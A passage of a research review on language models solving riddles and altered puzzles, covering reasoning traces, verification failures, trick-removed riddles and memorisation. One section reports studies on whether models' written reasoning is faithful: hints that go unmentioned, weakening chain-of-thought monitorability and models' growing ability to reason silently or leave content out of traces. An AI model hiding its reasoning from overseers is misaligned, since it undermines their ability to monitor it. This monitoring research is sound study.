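Literal reading can't explain most of these failures either. Even with four random riddles and their answers in the prompt, the models failed 77% of the time. Results varied much more between languages than between prompts. Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 57% of the Gujarati riddles but only 26% of the Telugu ones. The riddles differed between languages, but some of the variation is probably due to gaps in what the model knew of each language and culture, which a few examples couldn't fill.

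### A comparison that would separate the effects

To find out how examples help, a researcher could test a model on the same riddles in four conditions, each adding one kind of information to the one before. Every prompt includes the label.

| Condition | What it adds | What a rise at this step suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The statement that the question is a riddle | Literal reading without the label, if the score is higher than with no label |
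| Label and riddles without solutions | The style of the riddles | The label had not been enough for the model to recognise the kind of question |
| Label and riddles with answers | The form of the answers, and a chance to infer the tricks | The model needed help with the format or the tricks |
| Label and riddles with answers and reasoning | The steps from riddle to answer | The model needed to see a method |

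Mizumoto and colleagues report a gain from examples with reasoning, which could come from any of the last three rows. *RISCORE* separates answers from explanations, but neither it nor the Indian-language study includes a condition with unsolved riddles as examples. That condition matters most for testing literal reading, because it can help a model recognise riddles without showing it how to solve one.

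If the model scored equally well in all four conditions, it would already know what the examples teach. If it scored equally badly, its problem would probably lie elsewhere, for example in its knowledge of the language, its search for a second reading or its judgement of its own candidate answers. A rise only at the last step would be the best support for the view that models recognise riddles but don't know how to solve them. A fall would suggest that the examples had led the model to try the wrong tricks.

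Riddles without solutions may fail to help simply because the model misunderstands why they are in the prompt. Min and colleagues tried example texts without labels, and these were generally no better than no examples. Their models may not have treated the unlabeled texts as examples of the task. A current model could instead try to answer every riddle in the prompt. The researcher should therefore state that the extra riddles come from the same collection and need no answer.

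The third row combines two effects, because the example riddles show the model both the form of the answers and the tricks. Shuffling the answers, so that each example riddle is followed by the answer to another, would help separate these effects. This borrows the idea of random labels. If shuffled answers raised the score as much as correct ones, the model would probably have learned only the format. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the mismatched answers might have confused the model.

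The last row has a similar problem. Examples with reasoning can lead a model to write out its own reasoning, which may improve its answers even if it learns nothing about riddles. To prevent this, every condition should allow the same amount of reasoning and require the final answer on a separate line.

The example riddles must not appear in the test, and every condition that includes examples should use the same ones. A single set of examples can happen to be unusually helpful or unhelpful, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several sets. With five sets and 200 test riddles, the label-only condition takes 200 queries because it has no examples, and the other three conditions take 1,000 each, for a total of 3,200 short queries per model.

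## What the models' written reasoning shows

A model's reasoning trace may show directly that it read a riddle literally, which a comparison of scores can only suggest. A model that takes the samurai riddle for a history question will probably write about history, while one that treats it as possible wordplay will probably write about the sound of the word or the parts of the character.

### Signs of recognition in the NazoNazo traces

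In the traces that Mizumoto and colleagues examined, models wrote that they were stuck, returned to earlier ideas and, in one case, looked for "the 'Aha!' moment". Getting stuck and going back are weak evidence that a model recognized the question as a riddle, because someone trying to remember the capital of Mongolia may do both. Looking for an "aha" moment is much stronger evidence, since people don't expect one when recalling a fact.

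The paper claims that models recognised the riddles "without explicit task instructions". The main prompt can't support this claim because it names the genre, but the team used a separate prompt to collect the reasoning traces. The paper refers readers to an online repository for that prompt's wording. The traces are good evidence that the models recognised riddles unaided if the prompt leaves out the word nazonazo; otherwise, they show only that the models acted on the label. The paper's methods don't indicate that the prompt leaves the word out, so what the paper reports doesn't support the claim.

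The claim may also mean only that nobody told the models how to solve a nazonazo. Mizumoto and colleagues describe their main evaluation as "without task-specific instructions" too, although its prompt begins by asking for an answer to a nazonazo. Read this way, the claim would be plausible, but it wouldn't show whether the models need to be told that the question is a nazonazo.

The pilot could settle whether at least one model, DeepSeek R1, took the riddles literally. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the pilot it was given only the riddles. If the team kept that reasoning, someone could count how often R1 called the question a riddle or began looking for wordplay.

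### Counting verification failures

The best-known finding from the traces is about verification failures. Mizumoto and colleagues count a verification failure when a model names a correct answer as an explicit candidate in its trace but then gives a wrong final answer. The candidate must match an answer on their list of accepted variants word for word.

In an invented trace for the samurai riddle, a model notes that 侍 consists of a person and 寺, and suggests "temple" as the answer. It then objects that a temple isn't a kind of samurai, goes back to the history of the warrior class and answers "rōnin". This is a verification failure because the model found the second reading and proposed 寺, but then abandoned it for a wrong answer.

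The team reports rates for the four models with usable traces. The last column is the rest of each model's wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers with the correct answer in the trace | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.57% | 69.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.23% | 94.77% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25.00% | 75.00% |
| Grok 4 | 39.34% | 60.66% |

The benchmark has only 201 riddles, so the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash represents fewer than ten of them. In all four models, most wrong answers came from reasoning that never included the correct answer as a candidate. Mizumoto and colleagues accept this and don't claim that verification is the most common cause of error. They call it a "bottleneck" because a correct candidate can be lost at that step.

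The rates still matter a great deal for some models, including R1. R1 solved roughly 22% of the riddles in the pilot. If it did about as well when the team collected the traces, it failed about 78%. The correct answer appeared in the traces for 30.57% of the riddles it failed, which would be about 24% of all riddles. R1 would then have written down the correct answer to roughly 46% of the riddles and chosen it about half the time. People solved about 53%, so R1 may have been much closer to people at finding answers than at choosing them.

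### How the count can go wrong

Some matches may not be real candidates. A model that describes how 侍 is written has to mention 寺, even if it never proposes "temple" as an answer. The requirement for an explicit candidate should exclude such cases, but applying it takes judgement. Short answers can also appear by accident inside longer words. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by searching each trace for answers of similar length from other riddles. If these appear in 3% of the traces, a few of the apparent verification failures are probably accidental too.

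A formatting error can also look like a verification failure. Suppose a model settles on "temple" but adds its reason to the final answer, against the instructions. Automatic scoring marks the answer wrong, but the trace contains the accepted word, so a mechanical count would record that the model rejected the answer it gave. Someone has to read the final answers to remove these cases.

Long traces cause a different problem, because a model that lists 50 possible answers is more likely to include the correct one than a model that lists three, even if it has no better idea of why that answer fits. Grok 4's high rate could mean that it is bad at choosing between candidates, that it lists more of them, or both. A fair comparison between models would report the number of candidates per trace alongside the rate.

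The count can also miss real verification failures. A model might write "the building where monks live" without ever using the accepted word. It might also reason in English and write "temple", which a search for Japanese variants would not find. The team found no difference in accuracy between reasoning in Japanese and in English, but the language of the trace could still affect how many failures a word-for-word search finds.

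Mizumoto and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because of such omissions. This is right only if their count misses more real cases than it wrongly includes. Suppose a count finds 30 cases among 100 wrong answers. If it wrongly includes 5 and misses 10, the true number is 35. If it wrongly includes 10 and misses 5, it is 25. The team probably missed more cases than they wrongly included, because their inclusion rules were cautious, but only a check for both kinds of error could confirm this.

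### What a verification failure rules out

The correct answer to a riddle normally comes from a second, less obvious reading. If a model wrote down that answer as a candidate but didn't choose it, it had probably looked beyond the surface meaning, so literal reading is a poor explanation for its failure on that riddle. Labelling the task more clearly would be unlikely to help, because the model needed a better way to judge its candidates.

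A literal reader of the samurai riddle might still write 寺 without looking at the character, by reasoning that a runaway samurai would hide in a temple. To rule this out, a coder has to check how the model reached the candidate as well as whether it appears. A model that says the person has left the character has clearly found the second reading.

The count does not explain the other wrong answers, where the trace never mentions the correct answer. Such a trace may contain only literal ideas or a long, unsuccessful search for a pun, and the last column of the table includes both. As far as this count can show, literal reading could account for anywhere from none to about 69% of R1's wrong answers, and from none to about 95% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. To narrow these ranges, someone would have to read the traces without the correct answer and record what the model was trying to do.

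### False "aha" moments

Some of those traces may contain a false insight, in which a model presents the wrong trick as the right one. The hypothetical solver who drops a syllable from *samurai* and confidently answers *samui*, "cold", is an example. The answer is wrong, but it is good evidence that the solver recognized the question as a riddle, because a literal reader would have no reason to take the word apart. False insights can therefore rule out literal reading for some riddles that the model never solved.

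Mizumoto and colleagues connect both errors to the feelings that guide people's reasoning. When people think of an answer, they often feel that it is right or that something is off, and they use that feeling to decide whether to stop. Models that pass over a correct answer seem to lack a reliable equivalent. By contrast, a model that enthusiastically accepts a wrong answer stops too early.

The team plans to measure this by tagging exclamation marks near candidates, counting real and "pseudo-Aha!" moments separately. Exclamation marks are a crude sign because models differ in how often they use them. The team also plans to ask for a confidence rating with each answer, which would be a better measure. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, its announcements of success are weak evidence that it has solved the riddle.

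### Whether the traces can be trusted

All this evidence is open to the objection that a trace may not reflect the computation behind the answer. A model could reach its answer first and then write a plausible explanation of how it got there.

Mizumoto and colleagues have a good reply in the case of verification failures. There would be no reason to include a correct candidate that contradicts the final answer if the trace were written only to justify that answer. Even if the model mentioned the candidate only to dismiss it, the model still produced the correct answer and failed to recognise it as correct. In the abstract of the January 2026 version, Mizumoto and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that traces "can reflect genuine intermediate reasoning states". In the August 2026 version, they say only that verification failures are evidence against reading the traces as purely after-the-fact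 justification.

The more cautious wording is better because people who write justifications often mention alternatives in order to reject them, and a model trained on human writing could do the same. The second half of the reply still holds, because it requires only that the correct answer appeared in the trace. But that doesn't show that the model recognized the question as a riddle. When a trace begins "This is a riddle, so I should look for wordplay", the sentence might describe what the model goes on to do, or it might repeat the prompt and have no effect on the answer.

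To test verification without trusting the model's written reasoning, a researcher could give the model the same riddle in a new conversation with two candidate answers, the correct one and its own earlier wrong one, in random order. If it usually picks the correct answer, it can judge the candidates when it compares them directly, and it probably failed the first time because it stopped comparing too soon. If it still picks the wrong one, it can't tell which answer fits.

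Experiments with hints show that traces often leave out things that affect the answer. In Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, the researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 problems from each of four collections and added hints to some of the prompts. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o answered 17.5% correctly without a hint. When the prompt included the correct answer, described as restricted data, it answered 70.8% correctly but mentioned the hint in only 3.1% of its responses. Gemini rose from 68.5% to 94.4% when the prompt attributed the correct answer to a professor, and it never mentioned the hint. (These figures cover only responses in the required format, which was 71% to 73% of Gemini's.)

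Gemini behaved differently when the hint was a sum that it had to work out, mentioning the hint in more than 75% of its AIME responses. GPT-4o did so in only 13% to 14%, compared with 4% when the professor's hint gave the answer. On GSM-Hard, a set of school-level problems, it never mentioned the professor's plain answer but mentioned a sum with two operations 26% of the time. Models are apparently more likely to mention a hint in the trace if they have to work it out than if they can copy it.

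If riddles work the same way, models may recognize a riddle without writing that down, because recognition takes no calculation. They are more likely to write out the work of splitting a character and checking what remains, which takes several steps. A trace that never mentions riddles is therefore weak evidence that the model read the question literally, especially if it starts trying puns at once.

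Marioriyad and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which researchers altered the reasoning traces and found that the answer often stayed the same. This suggests that some written steps do not affect the answer, so even a clear statement of recognition needs support from what the model does next.

### Newer models can do more without writing

The NazoNazo traces come from models released by 2025, and traces from current models may be less informative. Models have always done some of their reasoning inside the network, between one token and the next, and *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 4,000 items to measure it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that reading models' reasoning is a promising but imperfect way to detect planned misbehaviour, and that changes in how developers build models could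 make it less useful.

Evidence from 2026 suggests this is happening. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take those students about 6 minutes.

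A model that can do this could surely solve many one-sentence riddles without writing down a candidate. The verification failure rate might then fall even if the model's judgement had not improved. If a model considers "temple" and rejects it without writing down either step, it makes the same mistake, but the mistake isn't counted. A lower rate in a newer model would be evidence of better judgement only if the model still wrote its candidates down.

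Models might also control what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at this even when told to. The AISI tests found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content on request, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Those tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out unasked. A model also has no obvious reason to hide that it has recognised a riddle.

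Silent reasoning is the bigger problem for riddle research, because a model can do it without intending to hide anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as initial training makes models better at predicting text, they also reason better without writing. It also found that later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can increase control over what a model writes. Since developers want models that predict text well, written reasoning will probably become less complete as models improve.

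### How to code traces for recognition

Traces are still useful if researchers code them systematically. Mizumoto and colleagues plan to do this in later work by tagging every candidate a model considers. A count of recognition would need its own codes, such as these:

| Code | What the trace contains | Example for the samurai riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Stated recognition | The model calls the question a riddle or says that it expects a trick | "This is probably a play on words" |
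| Shown recognition | The model tries a second reading without naming the question as a riddle | It removes the "person" part from 侍 |
| Literal reading | The model considers only the surface meaning | It compares historical terms for samurai without masters |
| Unclear | The trace is too short or vague to tell | It contains only the answer |

When the prompt calls the question a riddle, a model that also calls it one may just be repeating the label, so the statement is weak evidence of recognition. Traces from prompts without the label are the most informative. Coders should also record separately whether the final answer rests on a literal reading. A model can write that the question may be a trick, fail to find one and fall back on "rōnin", and a single code for the whole trace would hide that change.

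At least two people should code each trace independently, without knowing which model wrote it, which prompt the model received or whether the final answer was correct. Coders who know an answer was wrong may be quicker to see a misreading, so another team member should remove the final answer and any sentence that repeats the prompt before coding starts. A second pair of coders can judge the final answers separately.

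The coders' agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose that two coders decide whether each of 200 traces shows recognition. They both say yes to 150 and no to 26, and they disagree on 24, with each coder saying yes to half of those. They agree on 88% of the traces, which sounds excellent. But each says yes 81% of the time, so they would agree on about 69% even if they assigned their codes at random in those proportions (0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

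kappa = (0.88 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.61

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value of 0.61 indicates that the coders agree fairly well, but they should discuss the disputed cases and clarify the codes before drawing conclusions about rare literal readings.

The sample should also include control questions that are not riddles. Suppose coders find signs of recognition in 90 of 100 riddle traces. If they find the same signs in only 5 of 100 control traces, the model can tell riddles from ordinary questions. If they find them in 85, the model suspects a trick almost everywhere, so its suspicion of the riddles is weak evidence that it recognized them. Some controls should be ordinary questions on similar topics, and others should be riddles with the trick removed but the style kept. The researchers shouldn't tell the coders which questions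 are controls.

The sample should include correct answers as well as wrong ones and be large enough to find uncommon errors. If coders find no literal readings in 200 randomly chosen failed traces from one model, the true share among that model's failures is probably below 1.5%. This holds only if the coders can classify nearly all the traces. If they mark 40 of the 200 as unclear, literal reading could still explain up to a fifth of the failures in the sample.

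## Riddles with the trick removed

To test models for false alarms, Fascendini and colleagues changed a few words in riddles from the internet to remove the trick. They made 30 altered riddles this way, including the cowboy riddle, and kept the structure and roughly the length of the originals.

The idea comes from research on vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In his 2024 paper "The illusion-illusion", Tomer Ullman showed models that can interpret images similar pictures in which the lines really did differ in length. The models still reported an optical illusion.

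### Thirty riddles and their altered versions

In the experiments, the original riddle has the cowboy ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. In another riddle, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, they walk in the rain with three umbrellas.

Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses. The researchers put each question in a separate conversation, called it a "word problem" without mentioning riddles, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each had unlimited time to write answers to three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

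Fascendini and colleagues call a response *inventive* if it relies on wordplay, a double meaning or some other unusual reading, and *literal* if it takes the question at face value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded the models' responses, and a person independently coded 240 of them. The two sets of codes agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.90 for correctness and 0.81 for the type of reasoning.

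| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on genuine riddles | 84.9% | 50.5% |
| Correct on trick-removed riddles | 50.7% | 80.5% |
| Inventive reasoning on genuine riddles | 82.7% | 63.3% |
| Inventive reasoning on trick-removed riddles | 49.7% | 11.6% |

Models and people failed in opposite directions. When models got a trick-removed riddle wrong, they had invented a trick in 90.8% of cases. When people got a genuine riddle wrong, they had reasoned literally in 57.6% of cases. Combining these figures with the table gives a rough breakdown of 100 responses (the second row adds up to 101 because of rounding):

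| | Inventive and correct | Inventive and wrong | Literal and correct | Literal and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on genuine riddles | 42 | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Models on trick-removed riddles | 5 | 45 | 46 | 5 |

The first row shows that literal reading and failed solving can both lower a score. People got 29 riddles wrong after reading them literally and 21 wrong after looking for a trick. A label might have helped with the 29 but probably not with the 21.

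Literal reading was a much smaller problem for models. Only 17.3% of their responses to genuine riddles were literal, although the models weren't told that the questions were riddles. Some of those responses were correct, because the answer key classes the intended answer as literal for five of the 30 riddles. One of these asks what looks and acts like a cat but is not a cat, and the answer is a kitten. The models failed only 15.1% of the genuine riddles in total, which is the most that literal reading could have made them fail.

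### Riddles the models already knew

The genuine riddles were on the internet, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. To check, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They measured how much of the original wording the model reproduced in the right order, and counted a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 as near-verbatim. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo). There were also riddles that no model could complete.

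| Model | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on trick-removed riddles | Genuine riddles completed near-verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
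| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. This is weak evidence that recall was the cause, since more capable models may be better at both. Comparing riddles is more informative. When a model recalled a riddle better, it was more likely to solve that riddle but less likely to answer the altered version correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the genuine riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. For a model that would otherwise get each right half the time, that increase would raise accuracy to about 59% on the genuine riddle and lower it to about 43% on the altered one. Skill at solving riddles would not explain this, because it shouldn't make the altered version, which is easy, harder to answer.

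But a model can remember a riddle without making the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 13 of the 30 riddles near-verbatim and did about equally well on the genuine ones, so a test without altered riddles would have rated them about equal. On the altered riddles, they were 51 points apart. The gap is even larger in the paper's main results, which are regression estimates for a typical riddle. Opus fell from 98.8% on genuine riddles to 30.1% on altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

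The recall test probably misses some riddles that a model remembers, because a model can know a riddle's answer without knowing its exact words. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many of the riddles but completed only one near-verbatim. The high scores on genuine riddles are therefore limited evidence of recognition, because a model that remembers an answer can give it without recognizing the question as a riddle.

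### Telling riddles apart and leaning towards tricks

Accuracy mixes up how well a solver can tell riddles from plain questions and which way it leans when unsure. *Signal detection theory*, a method from psychology, separates the two. It uses the *hit rate*, here the share of genuine riddles that get inventive reasoning, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of trick-removed riddles that get it. The method converts each rate into a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, and a rate of 84% has one of about 1. Then:

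sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A sensitivity of 0 means the solver looks for tricks equally often in both kinds of question. A negative bias means it leans towards seeing tricks, and a positive bias means it leans towards plain readings.

| | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.95 | −0.47 |
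| People | 0.34 | −1.20 | 1.54 | +0.43 |

On these figures, the models distinguish the two kinds of question less well than people do, and they are biased towards seeing tricks. Correcting the bias alone would reduce false alarms but not eliminate them, and the models would miss more riddles. With a bias of 0 and the same sensitivity, they would look for a trick in about 68% of genuine riddles and 32% of trick-removed ones.

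This calculation is only an illustration. Fascendini and colleagues did not analyse their data this way, and the rates pool very different models, riddles and people. The average describes neither Opus nor Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's regression estimates give Opus a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a bias of −1.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro a sensitivity of about 3.8 and almost no bias.

The difference in sensitivity also depends on the five genuine riddles with literal answers. A solver who answers those literally is right, but the calculation counts the answer as a miss. In the extreme case where all the inventive responses to genuine riddles came from the other 25, the hit rates on those 25 would be about 99% for models and 76% for people. The sensitivities would then be about 2.4 for models and 1.9 for people, so models would have the higher sensitivity. This case is unlikely, because the coding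 instructions class metaphors and mathematical tricks as inventive, which could cover several answers to the five riddles. The lean towards tricks is the safer conclusion because it appears under either assumption.

### How much the set-up matters

The researchers report that no model used a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, but they switched thinking off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If any of those models thinks by default, hidden reasoning may have affected its score. This matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its result is so different from the rest. The prompt left little room for visible reasoning, so the experiment mainly measured the models' quick answers.

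Calling the questions "word problems" could have influenced the results too. The phrase suggests a school exercise with a definite solution, which might encourage a plain calculation, but it also suggests the question was set to test the reader. A version with no introduction would show how much the phrase matters. People read the same questions, but they saw six in a row, so they could learn along the way that some had no trick, unlike a model answering each question in a new conversation.

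Some of the altered questions are odd. In one, a boat is full of people, with more than a single person on board, and the reader has to explain how that is possible. There is nothing to explain, so a reader may reasonably wonder what the question is really about. In another, a girl is holding an open book and reading it, and the reader has to say how she is using it. People still answered 80.5% of the altered questions correctly, so most of them were clear enough. But wrong answers to the more natural questions, such as the one about the cowboy leaving on Monday, are better evidence that a model has ignored the text.

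At least one altered question can't detect the error. In the original riddle, the largest of a circle, a square and a triangle is the triangle, because its name has the most letters. The altered version offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. The rectangle is the right answer, but its name also has the most letters, so a model that counted letters would still be right.

The scoring rules also affect the results. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one intended answer per question (*strict* scoring). After seeing the responses, they added a *permissive* scheme that also accepts other answers that make sense, such as that three girls could stay dry under one umbrella because it is a big one. They used permissive scoring for the main results. It raised people's score on genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%, but on trick-removed riddles only from 77.4% to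 80.5%.

Permissive scoring also counts some false alarms as correct. If a solver explains the altered cowboy riddle by saying that the horse is called Sunday and the man left on Monday, the answer is right under permissive scoring but wrong under strict scoring. The answer fits the text, but the solver has still invented a trick, so it helps to code the type of reasoning separately from correctness. The main finding holds under both schemes. The models' odds of a correct answer were about 11 times higher on genuine riddles than on altered ones under permissive scoring, and about 14 times higher under strict scoring.

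The coding model was shown which version of each question it was judging, and its instructions included a note that the trick no longer applied in the altered version. The list of valid answers for permissive scoring also included the type of reasoning behind each one. This information could have influenced how the model coded unclear responses. Agreement with the human coder makes a large distortion unlikely, but coders who did not know the version would have been a stronger check.

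### Is it reasonable to expect a trick?

The models may be making a sensible bet, because almost every text worded like a riddle has a trick, and a solver who has learned from such texts should expect one. Signal detection theory allows a rough check. Assuming both kinds of error are equally bad, the models' tendency to expect a trick would be the best policy if about 61% of such questions had tricks, and the people's would be best if about 34% did. If 95% of riddle-like questions really have tricks, the models should expect them even more strongly than they do.

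Fascendini and colleagues reply that this objection doesn't change their conclusion, because the models do not check whether the content of the question calls for a trick, whether one calls the behaviour pattern matching or rational inference. They are right about questions whose wording allows only one reading. A strong expectation should decide between readings only when the text allows more than one, and there is only one way to read a question about a man who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The objection can explain why models favour tricks when a question is ambiguous, but not why they treat this one as ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show that a model can do very well on genuine riddles while inventing tricks in few of the altered ones.

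A better defence of the models is that someone who types a famous riddle with one word changed may have made a mistake. Answering the original would then be helpful, as long as the answer mentioned the correction. The models had a chance to mention it, because Fascendini and colleagues asked for an explanation with every answer.

### Familiar wording or a missing ability

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. A model might fail an edited puzzle because it remembers the original or because it can't solve the easy version. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote a third version that kept the easy version's logic but changed the setting.

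One puzzle is about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3, so two colours can disappear together only if their counts differ by a multiple of 3. No two of these counts do, so the answer is no. The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple one can meet a yellow one, and all become maroon. The reworded version replaces the chameleons with football fans who change teams.

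The researchers tested all three versions for 64 of the puzzles. Averaged over nine models, accuracy was 68% on the originals, 52% on the altered puzzles and 62% on the reworded ones. All nine models did better after the rewording, so the familiar text caused some of their errors on the altered puzzles. But they still failed 38% of the reworded puzzles, which had equally simple logic, so missing the change doesn't explain every failure on the altered puzzles.

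The solutions gave further evidence that models were relying on memory. The researchers use the term "delirium" for cases in which a model gives a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to the one for the original puzzle. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did this on 22 of the 97 altered puzzles. A correct answer can also show signs of memory. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it only showed that the usual proof of impossibility no longer worked, and never described the simple pairing that solves the puzzle. A scorer who checked only the answer would have missed this.

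### Reading the change and overriding it

A model may also detect the change and then reject it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 altered puzzles. One is based on the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows from month to month. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One reasoning model rejected this as too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and worked out the usual growing sequence.

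To measure how often this might be happening, Jang and colleagues had another model check the first 15 paragraphs of each response for steps from the correct solution. If it found any, they counted the response as having understood the conditions. The table shows four models that can run with thinking on or off. Each model answered every puzzle 16 times.

| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Conditions understood, off | Conditions understood, on |
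|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

With thinking on, the two Qwen models showed signs of understanding the conditions more often but gave far fewer correct answers. They seem to have reached the plain reading and then abandoned it. This resembles a verification failure on a genuine riddle, where the model abandons the clever reading instead. This measure of understanding is rough, since a response can contain a correct step without the model having understood the whole question. The 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so one badly worded idea could affect many items.

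### When a new trick replaces the old one

An altered puzzle is a fair test for false alarms only if its plain reading gives the answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants with new answers. They report that leading models were almost perfect on the originals, but the best model on the variants, o3, solved only 59.7% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

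Some of these failures look like clear cases of a model repeating a memorized answer. One classic riddle asks which room is safest, and the answer is the one with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When a variant changed three years to three days, one model still chose the lions, explaining that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

Other variants contain a trick of their own. A man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog arrives without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet". The expected answer is that the dog is bald, so a model that says the river was frozen is marked wrong. Ice is unlikely in hot weather, but the expected answer still depends on an unusual reading of the words. A model may therefore fail this item because it missed a trick, not because it assumed one that wasn't there. The researchers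 rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers, for example by asking whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

In a third variant, there is an ant on each corner of a triangle, all of them "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the probability of a head-on collision. The intended answer is zero, since they all walk the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude each gave three in four, the answer to the original puzzle. One response explicitly interpreted the phrase to mean that the ants randomly pick a direction. Under the answer key, this counts as a false alarm, but it's also a reasonable guess at the intended meaning of a badly written sentence.

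*Misguided Attention*, an online collection that cpldcpu (2024) assembled with other contributors, has the same mixture. Some items have plain answers. In one, a dead cat goes into Schrödinger's box, so the probability that it comes out alive is zero. Others have a new catch. In one of these, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the question is what the thief who stole them paid for the ball. Some have no solution, such as measuring exactly 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug. For several short riddles, the collection gives only an answer that is wrong. The riddle "I'm tall when I'm young, and I'm taller when I'm old", for example, comes with the note "Definitely not a candle". Such a note is enough to detect a remembered answer but not to score any other answer fairly.

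It would be better to report separate scores for puzzles whose plain reading is now correct, puzzles with a different trick, and puzzles with no solution. A researcher who combines them in one score can't tell false alarms from missed tricks.

### Telling the model that the puzzle has changed

The prompts in *Misguided Attention* contain no warning that they are altered versions of known problems. Jang and colleagues didn't add a general warning to PuzzleTrivial either. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, and they added a phrase such as "find the simplest valid solution" to puzzles that would otherwise have several plausible answers. In one example, the question included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

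Jang and colleagues tested three versions of a hint telling Qwen3-32B that the question contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. They used altered mathematics problems, not the puzzles. With the hints, accuracy rose from 30% to 36–43% on problems from AIME, the mathematics competition, and from 31% to 32–41% on another set. On the original problems, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the score without a hint. This suggests that the model made some of the errors because it did not take the question as written, but most of the errors remained with the hints.

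Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a much longer prompt, in which they told models to read the problem twice, work step by step and check the result, and forbade "external knowledge or memorized solutions". Five open-weight models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points on the variants. Because the prompt changed several things at once, the gain can't be attributed to the ban on memorised solutions.

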